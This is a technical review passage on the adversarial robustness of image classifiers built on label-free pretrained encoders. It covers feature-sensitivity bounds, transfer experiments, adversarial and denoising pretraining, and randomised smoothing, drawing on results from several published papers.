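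*Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack* (2026) trains a generator to make a separate perturbation for each image while letting the attacker control the outcome. The paper claims the first targeted attack on pretrained encoders, although Petrov and Kwiatkowska had already moved one image's features towards another's in 2022. *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-Trained Encoders* still treats attacks that work across tasks as a significant risk.

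### A supervised substitute or the encoder itself

An attacker who has only a supervised substitute is at a disadvantage against a label-free encoder. Attacks transfer poorly between a supervised and a contrastive ResNet, and in the digit experiment of Szegedy and colleagues, perturbations made for supervised networks rarely fooled the autoencoder classifier. For reconstruction encoders, though, no comparison has held the architecture fixed. But an attacker who suspects that the target uses a label-free encoder can prepare the attack on a public label-free encoder, and one who can query the classifier may not need a substitute at all.

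Having different fragile features gives an encoder little protection against an attacker who has access to it, because the attacker can search for that encoder's own fragile features. With a sufficient budget, attacks on the features alone changed the answers of most classifiers, including those built on masked autoencoders. Keeping the head private doesn't prevent these attacks, although access to the head makes them stronger.

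## What the labelled stage puts back

Premise 4 of the argument for label-free encoders is that the labelled head cannot restore the fragile directions the encoder left out or weakened.

### One unit more or less

Suppose each example has a label $y=\pm1$ and eleven coordinates. One of them, the class coordinate, equals $0.1y$ plus Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.02. The other ten are independent of the class and of each other, each with a standard deviation of 1. The variance of the class coordinate is therefore $0.1^2+0.02^2=0.0104$, about a hundredth of that of any other coordinate.

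A linear autoencoder with ten units keeps the ten irrelevant coordinates and drops the class information. It still reconstructs 99.9% of the total variance. Premise 4 holds here, but no head on the autoencoder's features can classify better than guessing.

With an eleventh unit, the autoencoder keeps everything. A head trained on enough labelled examples puts nearly all its weight on the class coordinate and classifies more than 99.9999% of clean examples correctly ($\Phi(0.1/0.02)=\Phi(5)$). But a change of 0.1 in that coordinate moves the average example to the decision boundary. If the attacker can change each coordinate by up to 0.06, accuracy is 97.7%. It falls to 50% at a budget of 0.1 and 2.3% at 0.14. A supervised linear classifier trained on the raw coordinates learns the same rule and fails at the same budgets, so pretraining without labels has made no difference.

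The premise still fails in this example if the head gets little training. With 1,000 labelled examples, a squared-error loss and weights that start at zero, one gradient step of size 1 gives the class coordinate a weight of 0.1 and each irrelevant coordinate a chance weight of about 0.03. The class then moves the score by 0.01, while the irrelevant coordinates add noise of about 0.1, so accuracy is only 54%. Further training raises the class weight to about 9.6, and the classifier becomes accurate and fragile at the same time. Stopping early could help only if the features also included a robust class direction with more variance, like the strong measurement in the favourable linear case, because gradient descent learns such a direction sooner.

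### A bound on the damage to a linear head

For real networks, Nern, Georgi and colleagues (2022), in *On Transfer of Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Downstream Tasks*, prove how far an encoder's stability limits the damage an attack can do to a linear head. Let $W$ be the head's weight matrix, with one row $w_k$ per class, so that the scores are $Wf(x)$. The encoder's adversarial sensitivity score is the furthest that an allowed perturbation can move the features, averaged over $n$ images:

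$$S=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\|f(x_i+\delta)-f(x_i)\|_2 .$$

Computing it requires images but no labels. If $\ell(x,y)$ is the classifier's cross-entropy loss on image $x$ with label $y$, then

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\ell(x_i+\delta,y_i)-\ell(x_i,y_i)\Big]\;\le\;2\,\max_k\|w_k\|_2\;S .$$

The left side is the average rise in the loss under the worst attack. The right side combines the length of the head's largest weight vector with the encoder's sensitivity.

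The proof uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality to show that when a perturbation moves the features, the classifier's score for class $k$ changes by at most $\|w_k\|_2$ times the distance they move. Cross-entropy depends on the gaps between scores, and one score can fall while another rises, so the loss can rise by at most twice the largest change in any score. Nern and colleagues then replace the attacker's perturbation with the one that moves the features furthest, which can only increase the bound, and average over the images.

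A more general version covers other losses by replacing the 2 with the loss's Lipschitz constant and using a matching norm of $W$. To extend the result from $n$ independently drawn images to the whole population, Nern and colleagues add $C\sqrt{\ln(2/\rho)/(2n)}$, where $C$ is the largest value the loss can take. The bound then holds with probability at least $1-\rho$.

They also give a condition for a single image. If the classifier predicts class $y$, no perturbation within the budget can change the prediction as long as

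$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\|f(x+\delta)-f(x)\|_2\;\le\;\min_{j\ne y}\frac{s_y(x)-s_j(x)}{\|w_y-w_j\|_2}.$$

The right side of the condition is the distance in feature space from the image to the nearest decision boundary. For the eleven-unit autoencoder, that distance is 0.1 for an average example. An $\ell_2$ perturbation of length $\epsilon$ moves the features by exactly $\epsilon$, so the condition gives the true size of the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction. Under an $\ell_\infty$ budget, the features can move by up to $\sqrt{11}\,\epsilon\approx3.3\epsilon$, so the condition guarantees robustness only up to a budget of about 0.03. The budget needed to change the prediction is still 0.1, because most of the extra movement is in directions that don't affect the head's output.

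The inequality for the loss is loose for the same reason, and also because the perturbation that moves the features furthest is rarely the one that harms the classifier most. Both results work in one direction only, so a stable encoder with a wide enough lead guarantees a robust classifier, but a classifier with an unstable encoder may still be robust. A low sensitivity score isn't enough by itself to guarantee robustness, because larger head weights can offset smaller features and leave the bound unchanged.

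Nern and colleagues tested the bound on two encoders adversarially trained with labels, one on CIFAR-100 and one on ImageNet. They froze the encoders and trained linear heads for CIFAR-10, Fashion-MNIST (greyscale images of clothing) and Intel Image (photos of scenes such as forests and streets). They attacked with 20-step PGD at 8/255 for the CIFAR-100 encoder and 1/255 for the ImageNet one. The bounds below follow from the weights and sensitivity scores they report.

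| Encoder trained on | New task | Sensitivity score $S$ | Measured rise in loss | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 0.98 | 0.74 | 8.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | Fashion-MNIST | 2.11 | 0.80 | 19 |
| CIFAR-100 | Intel Image | 1.05 | 0.47 | 6.5 |
| ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 15.7 | 4.14 | 60 |
| ImageNet | Fashion-MNIST | 53.2 | 9.40 | 213 |
| ImageNet | Intel Image | 2.75 | 0.14 | 7.7 |

The bound was about 12 to 55 times the measured rise. The condition for single images was also conservative. With the CIFAR-100 encoder, 42.2% of CIFAR-10 images stayed correctly classified under PGD, but only 13.4% of images met the condition. Every image that met it survived the attack. This agrees with the theorem but does not certify those images, because Nern and colleagues also used PGD to estimate how far the features could move, and PGD can miss the true maximum.

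Although loose, the score was a useful warning of poor robustness before any head was trained. The ImageNet encoder scored 1.27 on ImageNet photographs but 15.7 on enlarged CIFAR-10 images and 53.2 on enlarged Fashion-MNIST images, and it lost most of its robustness on those two tasks. An encoder's stability therefore depends on the images it receives as well as on its training.

Nern and colleagues also measured an untrained network, whose random weights contained no label information. On simple drawn shapes, at an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 16/255, its sensitivity score was 29.3, compared with 23.8 for a network trained to predict the shapes' orientation and 2.3 for an adversarially trained one. At an $\ell_2$ budget of the same size, the untrained network was less sensitive than the ordinarily trained one, scoring 1.69 compared with 3.15, and the adversarially trained one scored 0.15. The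 scale of the features makes these comparisons rough, but lacking label information did not make the network nearly as stable as adversarial training did.

### When reconstruction survives an attack and classification does not

Reconstruction quality under attack might seem a convenient substitute for these measurements, since it also needs no labels. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How to Enhance Downstream Adversarial Robustness (almost) without Touching the Pre-Trained Foundation*, prove that it can be misleading. They show that there is a data distribution, an autoencoder and a classifier with the following losses, where $\eta$ is a small number that shrinks faster than $1/n$:

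| Loss | Clean input | Attacked input |
|---|---|---|
| Squared reconstruction error | 0 | at most of order $1/n$ |
| Cross-entropy of the classifier | of order $\eta$ | of order $-\log\eta$ |

The construction uses data that take only well-separated values. The autoencoder reproduces these values exactly and makes only a small error on perturbed inputs. The classifier gives the correct label a high probability on clean inputs but a low one on perturbed inputs. For example, with $n=1{,}000$ and $\eta=0.0001$, the squared error under attack would be about 0.001, while the classification loss would rise from about 0.0001 to 9.2. The losses can diverge because reconstruction error measures only how far the output moves, and the classifier may change abruptly over that distance.

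The classifier in this proposition takes the decoder's output as its input, while the hypothesis concerns a head on the encoder's features. The eleven-unit autoencoder shows that the same thing can happen with such a head. An attack that changes the class coordinate by 0.1 adds a squared reconstruction error of only 0.01, a thousandth of the total variance, but reduces accuracy to 50%. If the class signal and its noise were both ten times smaller, an added error of 0.0001 would be enough. A small reconstruction error under attack therefore doesn't guarantee a robust classifier.

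The proposition proves that such cases exist but does not estimate how often training produces them. It also requires a classifier that grows steeper as the reconstruction error shrinks. Liu and colleagues use the proposition to argue for a defence that leaves the pretrained model unchanged and places in front of it a separate autoencoder trained to keep its own features stable under attack.

### Moving frozen encoders to new tasks

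On ImageNet, some of the seven label-free ResNet-50 encoders were modestly more robust than the supervised one. *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* also transfers all eight encoders to nine other image datasets. With frozen encoders and linear heads, the supervised network lost 60% of its clean accuracy on average over the datasets and attacks. MoCo v3 lost 51%, SwAV 60%, and the rest between 54% and 57%. Encoders that lost more accuracy on ImageNet also tended to lose more on the new datasets, with a rank correlation of 0.93.

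As on ImageNet, these averages mix strong and weak attacks. The results of 20-step PGD at 0.25/255 vary much more from task to task:

| Encoder | Aircraft | Cars | Caltech-101 | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo v3 | 11.0% | 15.3% | 79.4% | 35.2% | 18.4% |
| VICReg | 10.2% | 13.9% | 74.3% | 34.6% | 21.0% |
| SimCLR | 3.4% | 3.4% | 64.9% | 23.5% | 8.9% |
| SwAV | 4.0% | 3.0% | 62.0% | 21.0% | 10.3% |
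| Supervised | 1.6% | 1.6% | 59.0% | 36.9% | 19.1% |

All seven label-free encoders beat the supervised one on aircraft models, car models and Caltech-101, a set of everyday object categories. None beat it on CIFAR-10, and only VICReg and Barlow Twins did on CIFAR-100. Under adversarial perturbations of 1/255, every classifier had less than 1% accuracy on every task except Caltech-101, where MoCo v3 kept 17.2% and the supervised network 1.6%.

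Part of the advantage on aircraft and cars may come from wider score gaps rather than less sensitive features. MoCo v3 classified 63.6% of clean car images correctly and the supervised network 47.1%, so MoCo v3's features evidently separated the car models better. A label-free encoder can therefore produce a more robust classifier on a new task by suiting that task better, even if the head amplifies fragile directions just as much.

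The researchers tried to measure that amplification. For a one-step attack, they divided the average distance the scores moved by the average distance the features moved. On ImageNet, this ratio was 17.4 for SwAV, 10.9 for MoCo v3 and 3.0 for the supervised network. The heads on label-free encoders amplified feature movements more, which would be expected if those features were smaller or less aligned with the classes. But the ratio depends on the scale of the features, and MoCo v3 kept more accuracy than the supervised network under this attack despite its higher ratio.

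A second ratio compares changes in the direction of the scores with changes in the direction of the features. Together, the two ratios explained 56% to 85% of the variation in lost accuracy among the frozen encoders, depending on the dataset. With only eight encoders, two unrelated predictors would explain about 29% on average, so this suggests that the head matters but doesn't precisely estimate its share.

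### Fine-tuning, segmentation and detection

The same study found that fine-tuning considerably narrows the difference between label-free and supervised encoders. Averaged over the encoders, image-specific attacks removed 60% of clean accuracy when these were frozen and 49% after fine-tuning. For these attacks, the rank correlation between these losses and those on ImageNet fell from 0.79 to 0.12, which suggests that training on the new labels largely replaced the directions the attacks exploit. For universal perturbations the correlation remained at 0.88, so weaknesses common to many images persisted much more after fine-tuning.

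The narrowing did not occur on every dataset. Under a one-step attack on CIFAR-10, the supervised network lost the least accuracy of the eight networks with a frozen encoder (53%) and the most after fine-tuning (35%). SwAV went from the largest loss (79%) to the smallest (17%). On CIFAR-100, only MoCo v3 and BYOL lost less than the supervised network after fine-tuning, and by no more than two percentage points. A one-step attack is weak, so these reversals may reflect how useful a single gradient is more than how close the decision boundary lies.

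The researchers attribute part of SwAV's improvement to reduced amplification, comparing its ratio of 17.4 before fine-tuning with 2.7 afterwards. But the first figure comes from ImageNet and the second from CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10, SwAV's ratio fell only from 3.0 to 2.7, which can hardly explain such a large change. On CIFAR-100, it fell substantially, from 6.4 to 3.0.

The advantage of label-free encoders mostly disappeared in segmentation, where a network assigns a class to every pixel. With frozen encoders on the Pascal VOC dataset, attacks reduced the overlap between predicted and true regions by 73% to 76% for label-free encoders and 78% for the supervised one. On street scenes from Cityscapes, the supervised encoder had the smallest reduction, 74%. The researchers suggest that the attacks mainly exploit the segmentation layers added after the encoder, although they did not test those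 layers separately.

Results were mixed for object detection, where a network draws boxes around objects. With frozen encoders on a dataset of pedestrians, the supervised network lost 79% of its detection score, while the label-free ones lost 75% to 85%. On COCO, a larger dataset with many kinds of object, the supervised network lost 67% and the label-free ones lost 50% to 60%. The label-free networks therefore kept an advantage in some cases, and its size depended on the dataset and on the layers that labelled training added.

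### Fragility that ImageNet pretraining passes on

The labelled stage can also fail to remove fragility that an encoder already has. *ImageNet Pre-training also Transfers Non-robustness* (Zhang, Sang and colleagues, 2021; conference version 2023) compared three ways of training a ResNet-18 classifier. One network was trained from scratch on the target task. The other two started from an ImageNet network, and either only a new head was trained or the whole network was fine-tuned. The table gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under ten-step PGD with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.5, which must be on a pixel scale of 0 to 255.

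| Task | From scratch | Frozen ImageNet encoder | Fine-tuned ImageNet encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pets | 60.6% / 40.2% | 86.5% / 3.4% | 89.8% / 15.7% |
| Flowers | 61.3% / 56.0% | 88.0% / 8.2% | 92.0% / 27.9% |
| Cars | 74.5% / 53.6% | 41.9% / 0.1% | 81.3% / 18.6% |
| Food | 74.5% / 28.2% | 58.6% / 0.7% | 78.9% / 22.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 95.4% / 57.3% | 78.5% / 0.0% | 95.5% / 1.3% |
| Alphabet | 100.0% / 99.9% | 59.6% / 0.0% | 99.9% / 2.9% |

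The networks trained from scratch kept the most accuracy under PGD on every task, including a seventh with objects in varied contexts. The most informative comparisons are on CIFAR-10 and Alphabet, a set of noisy letters the researchers made, because the fine-tuned and from-scratch networks had almost the same clean accuracy on those tasks.

However, PGD overstated some of the differences. Under AutoAttack at the same budget, the from-scratch flowers network's accuracy fell from 56.0% to 3.5%, below the fine-tuned network's 11.4%. The paper's claim that fine-tuned networks were less robust by every criterion is therefore too strong. A one-step attack on the food images at a budget of 2 was another exception. On pets and cars, all the networks had less than 6% accuracy under AutoAttack. The main finding still held on CIFAR-10, where the from-scratch network kept 18.6% accuracy and the fine-tuned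 one 0.4%, and on Alphabet, where the figures were 99.7% and 0.0%.

To find out where the weakness came from, Zhang and colleagues computed universal perturbations on the original ImageNet network. These clearly reduced the accuracy of the fine-tuned networks but barely affected the ones trained from scratch, so fine-tuning had left some of the encoder's fragile features in place. They also computed a universal perturbation on the finished Alphabet classifier and tested it on the same network at earlier stages of training. The perturbation already worked very well in the first few batches, before the network had learned much from the letters.

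A pattern that made the fine-tuned network classify an image as an "A" looked like noise to a person, but the network classified the pattern on its own as an "A" with 100% confidence. The corresponding pattern for the network trained from scratch contained visible edges of the letter. Robustness also tended to be lower when the new task's images differed more from ImageNet's, which matches the high sensitivity scores that Nern and colleagues found on unfamiliar images.

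These experiments show that an encoder can pass on fragile features to a task whose labels it was not trained on. The ImageNet encoder had learned from other labels, so the experiments do not compare supervised with label-free pretraining. An encoder trained by reconstruction could also pass on fragile features, and Ban and Dong's first-layer attack, which harmed fine-tuned masked autoencoders on ten new tasks, suggests that it does.

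### Freezing the encoder and what it costs

In the experiments of Zhang and colleagues, frozen encoders did worse under PGD than fine-tuned ones on every task, even though freezing prevents labels from reshaping the features. Nern and colleagues found that freezing can help or hurt robustness. Each entry below gives clean accuracy and accuracy under PGD, at the same budgets as before.

| Encoder trained on | New task | Frozen | Fine-tuned |
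|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 70.9% / 42.2% | 94.2% / 3.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | Fashion-MNIST | 84.0% / 56.2% | 95.1% / 40.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | Intel Image | 78.5% / 56.8% | 90.1% / 7.5% |
| ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 92.4% / 15.8% | 98.6% / 38.4% |
| ImageNet | Fashion-MNIST | 87.2% / 0.0% | 95.7% / 63.5% |
| ImageNet | Intel Image | 91.2% / 85.3% | 93.9% / 85.8% |

The encoder's stability on the new images before fine-tuning seems to explain the difference. The CIFAR-100 encoder was stable on CIFAR-10, but ordinary labelled training undid much of that stability, raising its sensitivity score from 0.98 to 8.93. Part of the rise reflects a change of scale, because the head's largest weight vector shrank from 4.4 to 1.3. Even so, the product of the sensitivity score and the size of that vector, which determines the bound, nearly tripled. The ImageNet encoder was very unstable on Fashion-MNIST,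 and fine-tuning lowered its score from 53.2 to 9.0. Training the head first and then fine-tuning everything made the ImageNet encoder still more robust, at 44.5% on CIFAR-10 and 73.9% on Fashion-MNIST. The same procedure left the CIFAR-100 encoder with only 1.4% robustness on CIFAR-10.

Even if reconstruction produced a stable encoder, fine-tuning it on clean labelled images could remove that stability. Huang and colleagues suspected that something similar happened to their masked autoencoder.

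Freezing the encoder usually lowers clean accuracy, and the size of the drop depends on how well the encoder's features suit the task. For the adversarially trained encoders, the drop ranged from about 3 points on Intel Image with ImageNet pretraining to 23 on CIFAR-10 with CIFAR-100 pretraining. For Zhang and colleagues' ordinary ImageNet encoder, it was about 3 points on pets but 39 on cars and 40 on letters. The eight encoders in *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* lost only 2 to 6 points on CIFAR-10 and 4 to 11 on CIFAR-100, but none had learned by reconstruction.

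Freezing the encoder probably lowers clean accuracy more for masked autoencoders, which are not trained to produce features that a linear head can separate. The frozen one that Petrov and Kwiatkowska tested had a clean accuracy of 71.8%, while the smaller one that Huang and colleagues fine-tuned reached 83.6%. Freezing such an encoder to keep labels out of its features may therefore lower clean accuracy by 12 points or more, and the head can still amplify any fragile class directions in those features.

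## Putting robustness into label-free pretraining

An encoder pretrained on unaltered images leaves the finished classifier fragile, whether or not the pretraining used labels. Engineers can attack the encoder during pretraining instead, and they don't need labels for that, because every pretraining method has a loss that an attacker can try to raise. Qi and Shah (2022), in *Adversarial Pretraining of Self-Supervised Deep Networks*, a survey, write the contrastive version as a min-max problem. The same form works for any label-free loss $L_{\mathrm{pre}}$:

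$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_x\ \max_{\|\delta\|_p\le\epsilon} L_{\mathrm{pre}}(x+\delta;\theta).$$

### What to attack when there are no labels

The attacker can try to spoil the reconstruction, raise the contrastive loss between two views $x_1$ and $x_2$, or move the features:

$$\max_\delta\|x-g(f(x+\delta))\|_2^2,\qquad \max_\delta L_{\mathrm{CL}}(x_1+\delta,\,x_2),\qquad \max_\delta\|f(x+\delta)-f_0(x)\|_2^2 .$$

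In the attack on the features, $f_0$ is a frozen copy of the encoder from before the adversarial training. Without this copy, the encoder could reach zero loss by giving every image the same features. Training against this attack directly lowers the sensitivity score in Nern and colleagues' bound. *Toward Adversarially Robust World Models* (2026) applies one such method, FARE, to the encoders of world models, which are networks that predict how an environment will change.

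Training against attacks on the reconstruction may not help the classifier. In the earlier example with one faint class coordinate and ten irrelevant ones, an $\ell_2$ attack of length $\epsilon$ causes a squared error of $\epsilon^2$ in the eleven-unit autoencoder. The ten-unit autoencoder, which drops the class coordinate, has an average error of $\epsilon^2+0.0104$. The eleven-unit autoencoder therefore has the lower adversarial reconstruction loss at every $\epsilon$, even though its classifier is fragile.

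### One training loop

*Robust Pre-Training by Adversarial Contrastive Learning* gives a complete procedure. For each batch of 512 images, the training program does the following:

1. It makes two altered views of every image, $x_1$ and $x_2$, with random crops and colour changes.
2. It runs five steps of PGD to find perturbations $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$, each within 8/255, that raise the contrastive loss between $x_1+\delta_1$ and $x_2+\delta_2$.
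3. It adds the losses on the clean and perturbed views:

$$L=L_{\mathrm{CL}}(x_1,x_2)+L_{\mathrm{CL}}(x_1+\delta_1,\,x_2+\delta_2).$$

4. It adjusts the encoder and the projection head to reduce $L$, then moves on to the next batch.

The program repeats this for 1,000 epochs. Batch normalisation layers rescale features using their average and spread, which differ between clean and perturbed images, so the program keeps a separate set of parameters for each. The finished classifier uses the set from the perturbed images. Simpler versions, which perturb one or both views and omit the separate clean loss, worked less well.

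### Which stage makes the classifier robust

Chen, Liu and colleagues applied adversarial training to three label-free tasks on CIFAR-10 in *Adversarial Robustness* (2020). The network predicts how far an image has been turned in Rotation, the order of shuffled patches in Jigsaw, and which patch belongs in a hidden position in Selfie. With Selfie, robust accuracy was 3.83 points higher than with adversarial training from scratch, and clean accuracy was 1.3 points higher.

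The labelled stage in that comparison was also adversarial, so the gain doesn't show how much the attacks during pretraining contributed. Other runs by Chen and colleagues separate the two stages. The table gives their accuracy under 20-step PGD at 8/255.

| Pretraining | Labelled stage | Selfie | Rotation | Jigsaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | adversarial, whole network | 47.22% | 47.22% | 47.22% |
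| Clean | adversarial, whole network | 50.42% | 50.95% | 50.94% |
| Adversarial | adversarial, whole network | 51.05% | 50.40% | 49.61% |
| Adversarial | adversarial, pretrained layers frozen | 37.65% | 45.10% | 32.59% |
| Adversarial | clean, pretrained layers frozen | 6.30% | 18.22% | 2.68% |
| Adversarial | clean, whole network | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

Clean pretraining accounts for 3.20 points of Selfie's 3.83-point gain. Adding attacks to pretraining raised Selfie's score by another 0.63 points but lowered Rotation's by 0.55 and Jigsaw's by 1.33. Clean pretraining alone also gave most of the reduction in training time. Adversarial fine-tuning took 99 epochs without pretraining, 45 to 60 after clean pretraining, and 46 to 50 after adversarial pretraining.

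Clean fine-tuning of the whole network removed all the robustness. Freezing the pretrained layers preserved some of it, but those layers were only the first three blocks of a ResNet-50. The labelled stage trained the rest of the network from random weights, which could introduce far more new fragile directions than training a linear head would.

*Robust Pre-Training by Adversarial Contrastive Learning* also followed pretraining with adversarial training on labelled data. With a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the pretraining raised robust accuracy from 49.36% to 52.82% and clean accuracy from 79.90% to 82.19%. With a larger network, robust accuracy rose by only 1.26 points. Clean pretraining produced most of the gain in Chen and colleagues' experiments, so it is unclear from these results alone how much the attacks during pretraining helped.

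Fan, Liu and colleagues (2021) made the more telling comparison in *When Does Contrastive Learning Preserve Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Finetuning?* They froze each encoder, trained a linear head on clean images, and attacked the resulting classifier. They also fine-tuned the same encoders adversarially. The table covers their own method (AdvCL), the 2020 contrastive method (ACL), a combination of Chen and colleagues' three tasks, and RoCL, another contrastive method from 2020. All the pretraining was adversarial, and the attack budget is again 8/255 on CIFAR-10.

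| Pretraining | PGD, clean linear head | AutoAttack, clean linear head | AutoAttack, adversarial fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 44.4% | 42.2% | 46.2% |
| Three tasks combined | 18.2% | 16.1% | 48.1% |
| RoCL | 39.5% | 28.4% | 47.9% |
| ACL | 42.9% | 39.1% | 49.3% |
| AdvCL | 50.5% | 42.6% | 49.8% |

With a clean linear head, the encoders' robust accuracy under AutoAttack ranged from 16% to 43%. After adversarial fine-tuning, they were all within four points of one another, so an adversarial labelled stage hides most of the difference in pretraining. The clean-head results show that a classifier can inherit robustness from label-free pretraining. The best label-free encoder did about as well as the one trained adversarially with labels. AdvCL appeared to be six points ahead under PGD, but its lead under AutoAttack was 0.35 points.

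The robustness also carried over to another dataset. Fan and colleagues took encoders pretrained on CIFAR-10 and trained a linear head on each, using clean images from STL-10, a set of photographs in ten classes. Under AutoAttack, accuracy was 25.7% with AdvCL, 25.3% with ACL and 22.3% with the supervised encoder.

AdvCL changes the contrastive loop in three ways. It adds the original image as a third view and attacks that instead of the cropped and recoloured views. The high-frequency part of the image becomes a fourth view. The encoder also learns to predict pseudo-labels, which come from clustering images with similar features. Attacking the original image mattered most, raising robust accuracy from about 42% to 50% when Fan and colleagues compared the versions using PGD and a clean linear head. They argue that perturbing heavily altered crops prepares an encoder poorly for attacks on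 whole images. Adding the high-frequency view changed robust accuracy by only 0.26 points.

The pseudo-labels add class-like information to the pretraining, and they raised the classifier's robust accuracy from 48.9% to 50.5%. Clusters computed by a SimCLR encoder trained only on CIFAR-10 still raised it to 50.1%. If a lack of class information protected an encoder, pseudo-labels should have lowered robust accuracy.

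### An autoencoder trained against another autoencoder

Vigouroux and Picard (2018), in *FUNN*, applied the same idea to reconstruction. They trained two autoencoders on MNIST. The attacker $A$ alters an image, and the defender $D$ tries to recover the original from the altered version. Their objectives are

$$\min_D\ \mathbb{E}\,\|x-D(A(x))\|^2,\qquad \min_A\ \mathbb{E}\,\|A(x)-x\|^2\ \ \text{subject to}\ \ \mathbb{E}\,\|x-D(A(x))\|^2\ge\beta .$$

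The attacker looks for the smallest change that causes a reconstruction error of at least $\beta$, which is set to 0.01. Both networks first learn to reconstruct images, and then only the attacker's decoder and the defender's encoder continue to train. Because the defender's decoder no longer changes, the defender can recover the original image only if its encoder gives altered images nearly the same features as clean ones. The reconstruction loss therefore effectively penalizes changes in the features.

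The labelled stage was clean. Vigouroux and Picard froze the defender's encoder and trained a small classifier on unaltered digits, which reached about 97% accuracy, as did a classifier on an ordinary autoencoder. They then ran several attacks on both:

| Attack | Success against ordinary autoencoder | Success against trained defender |
|---|---|---|
| DeepFool, $\ell_2$, 50 steps | 94.41% | 0.54% |
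| DeepFool, $\ell_\infty$, 50 steps | 100% | 4.13% |
| One-step gradient, budget 0.005 | 0.41% | 1.61% |
| Iterative gradient, budget 0.005 | 1.04% | 1.25% |
| Single pixel | 9.17% | 4.72% |
| Local search over pixels | 44.41% | 27.51% |

The large gains against DeepFool do not last when the attack runs longer. With 200 steps instead of 50, the $\ell_\infty$ version succeeded on 89.20% of the digits. The $\ell_2$ version reached 15.25% after 1,000 steps. DeepFool has no fixed limit on perturbation size, so its failure at 50 steps shows only that the search was slow. The successful $\ell_2$ perturbations had an average length of 0.73 after 1,000 steps, compared with 1.25 for the ordinary autoencoder at 50 steps. The successes may have come from the easiest digits, but these figures are no evidence that fooling the defender required larger perturbations.

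The defender also did poorly against gradient attacks with a fixed budget. Even with a budget of 0.005, a sixtieth of the usual one on MNIST, it did slightly worse than the ordinary autoencoder. Vigouroux and Picard report that one-step attacks with more noise succeeded nearly 100% of the time, which they expected because the defender had trained only on small changes. They could not raise $\beta$ much, because the attacker then turned the digit black.

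Another weakness is that the attacker is a network that produces its perturbation in a single pass, so the defender learns to resist only the perturbations this network has learned to make. PGD instead runs a new search for each image against the current encoder.

Adversarial pretraining of masked autoencoders can target more than pixels. According to Qi and Shah, ADIOS trains a network to choose which parts of the image to hide, and AdPE perturbs each patch's position information. They stress that adversarial pretraining often aims at more useful features instead of robustness. In masked prediction, a harder task can stop the encoder from filling gaps by copying nearby patches. A masked autoencoder described as "adversarial" may therefore never have been trained on perturbed pixels.

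### Pretraining on noise, and guarantees

Training an encoder to remove random noise takes less computation, because the program doesn't have to search for perturbations. *Beyond Pretrained Features* (2023) replaces mask prediction with denoising, a task it calls noisy image modelling. The pretrained model then both supplies features for the classifier and removes adversarial perturbations by denoising. The noise level varies at random during pretraining, so that users can later trade clean accuracy for robustness. The paper reports that the method is more robust than masked modelling and comparable to a recent form of adversarial training.

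That claim depends heavily on the attack used to test it, since autoencoders placed before a classifier had looked just as effective until researchers attacked the autoencoder and classifier as one network. If the defence adds random noise, a convincing test also has to average the gradients over many samples of the noise.

A classifier that tolerates noise can also come with a guarantee that does not depend on any attack. In randomised smoothing, the system makes many copies of the image, adds independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ to each, and returns the class predicted most often. If that class has a probability $p>1/2$ under the noise, no perturbation with an $\ell_2$ length below

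$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can change the answer. The reason is that noise blurs the decision boundary. Shifting the image by a length $r$ can lower $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ by at most $r/\sigma$, however the underlying network behaves.

With $\sigma=0.5$ and $p=0.99$, the certified $\ell_2$ radius is 1.16. On a 224-by-224 colour image, an $\ell_\infty$ perturbation of 0.76/255 can reach that radius, so the guarantee covers less than a fifth of the usual $\ell_\infty$ budget of 4/255. More noise gives a larger radius only if the classifier still labels the noisier images correctly.

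Denoising pretraining suits this scheme because the encoder has already learned to extract information from noisy images. *Denoising Masked AutoEncoders Help Robust Classification* (2022) describes an autoencoder that combines noise with masking. Training on noise barely helped earlier networks, but tolerance of noise can help here because smoothing classifies an image by a vote over noisy copies. The guarantee applies to that vote, and the same encoder may be fragile when it classifies a single clean image. The formula holds for any network, supervised or not, so label-free pretraining can help only by raising $p$.

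Chen and colleagues tried replacing the attacks in their pretraining with random noise. When they then fine-tuned the whole network adversarially, robust accuracy was 50.2% to 51.3%, about the same as with adversarial pretraining. When they froze the pretrained layers and trained the rest adversarially, robust accuracy was 30.6% to 34.2%. This was well below the results of adversarial pretraining for Selfie and Rotation, and slightly above them for Jigsaw.

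### A theory of inherited robustness

Xing, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Better Representations via Adversarial Training in Pre-Training*, explain mathematically why robustness can pass to a classifier whose head learns only from clean images. They assume that each input is a rotated mixture of hidden features plus noise:

$$z=Mx+\xi .$$

The matrix $M$ is a rotation, and $\xi$ is Gaussian noise. The $d$ hidden features in $x$ are independent and symmetric around zero, and only about $k$ of them are active (non-zero) at once, with $k$ much smaller than $d$. The label depends on a weighted sum of all the features.

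The network has a single hidden layer. Each unit computes a weighted sum of the input and passes the sum on only if its size exceeds a threshold. Xing and colleagues consider only networks whose thresholds block the noise but let active features through. Each unit in these networks also responds to at most $m$ features, with weights of similar size. Pretraining changes the hidden weights but does not train the output layer freely. The attacker takes one gradient step with a small $\ell_2$ budget.

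A unit is called purified if it responds to a single feature. An attacker can influence the output only through units that are switched on. If every unit is purified, these units expose only the $k$ active features, and the output's sensitivity is of order $\sqrt{k}$. If each unit mixes $m$ features, an active feature also switches on the paths of inactive features that share its unit, and sensitivity can grow to order $\sqrt{mk}$. With ten active features and ten features per unit, $\sqrt{k}$ is about 3.2 and $\sqrt{mk}$ is 10. Elhage and colleagues studied the same kind of interference in small networks.

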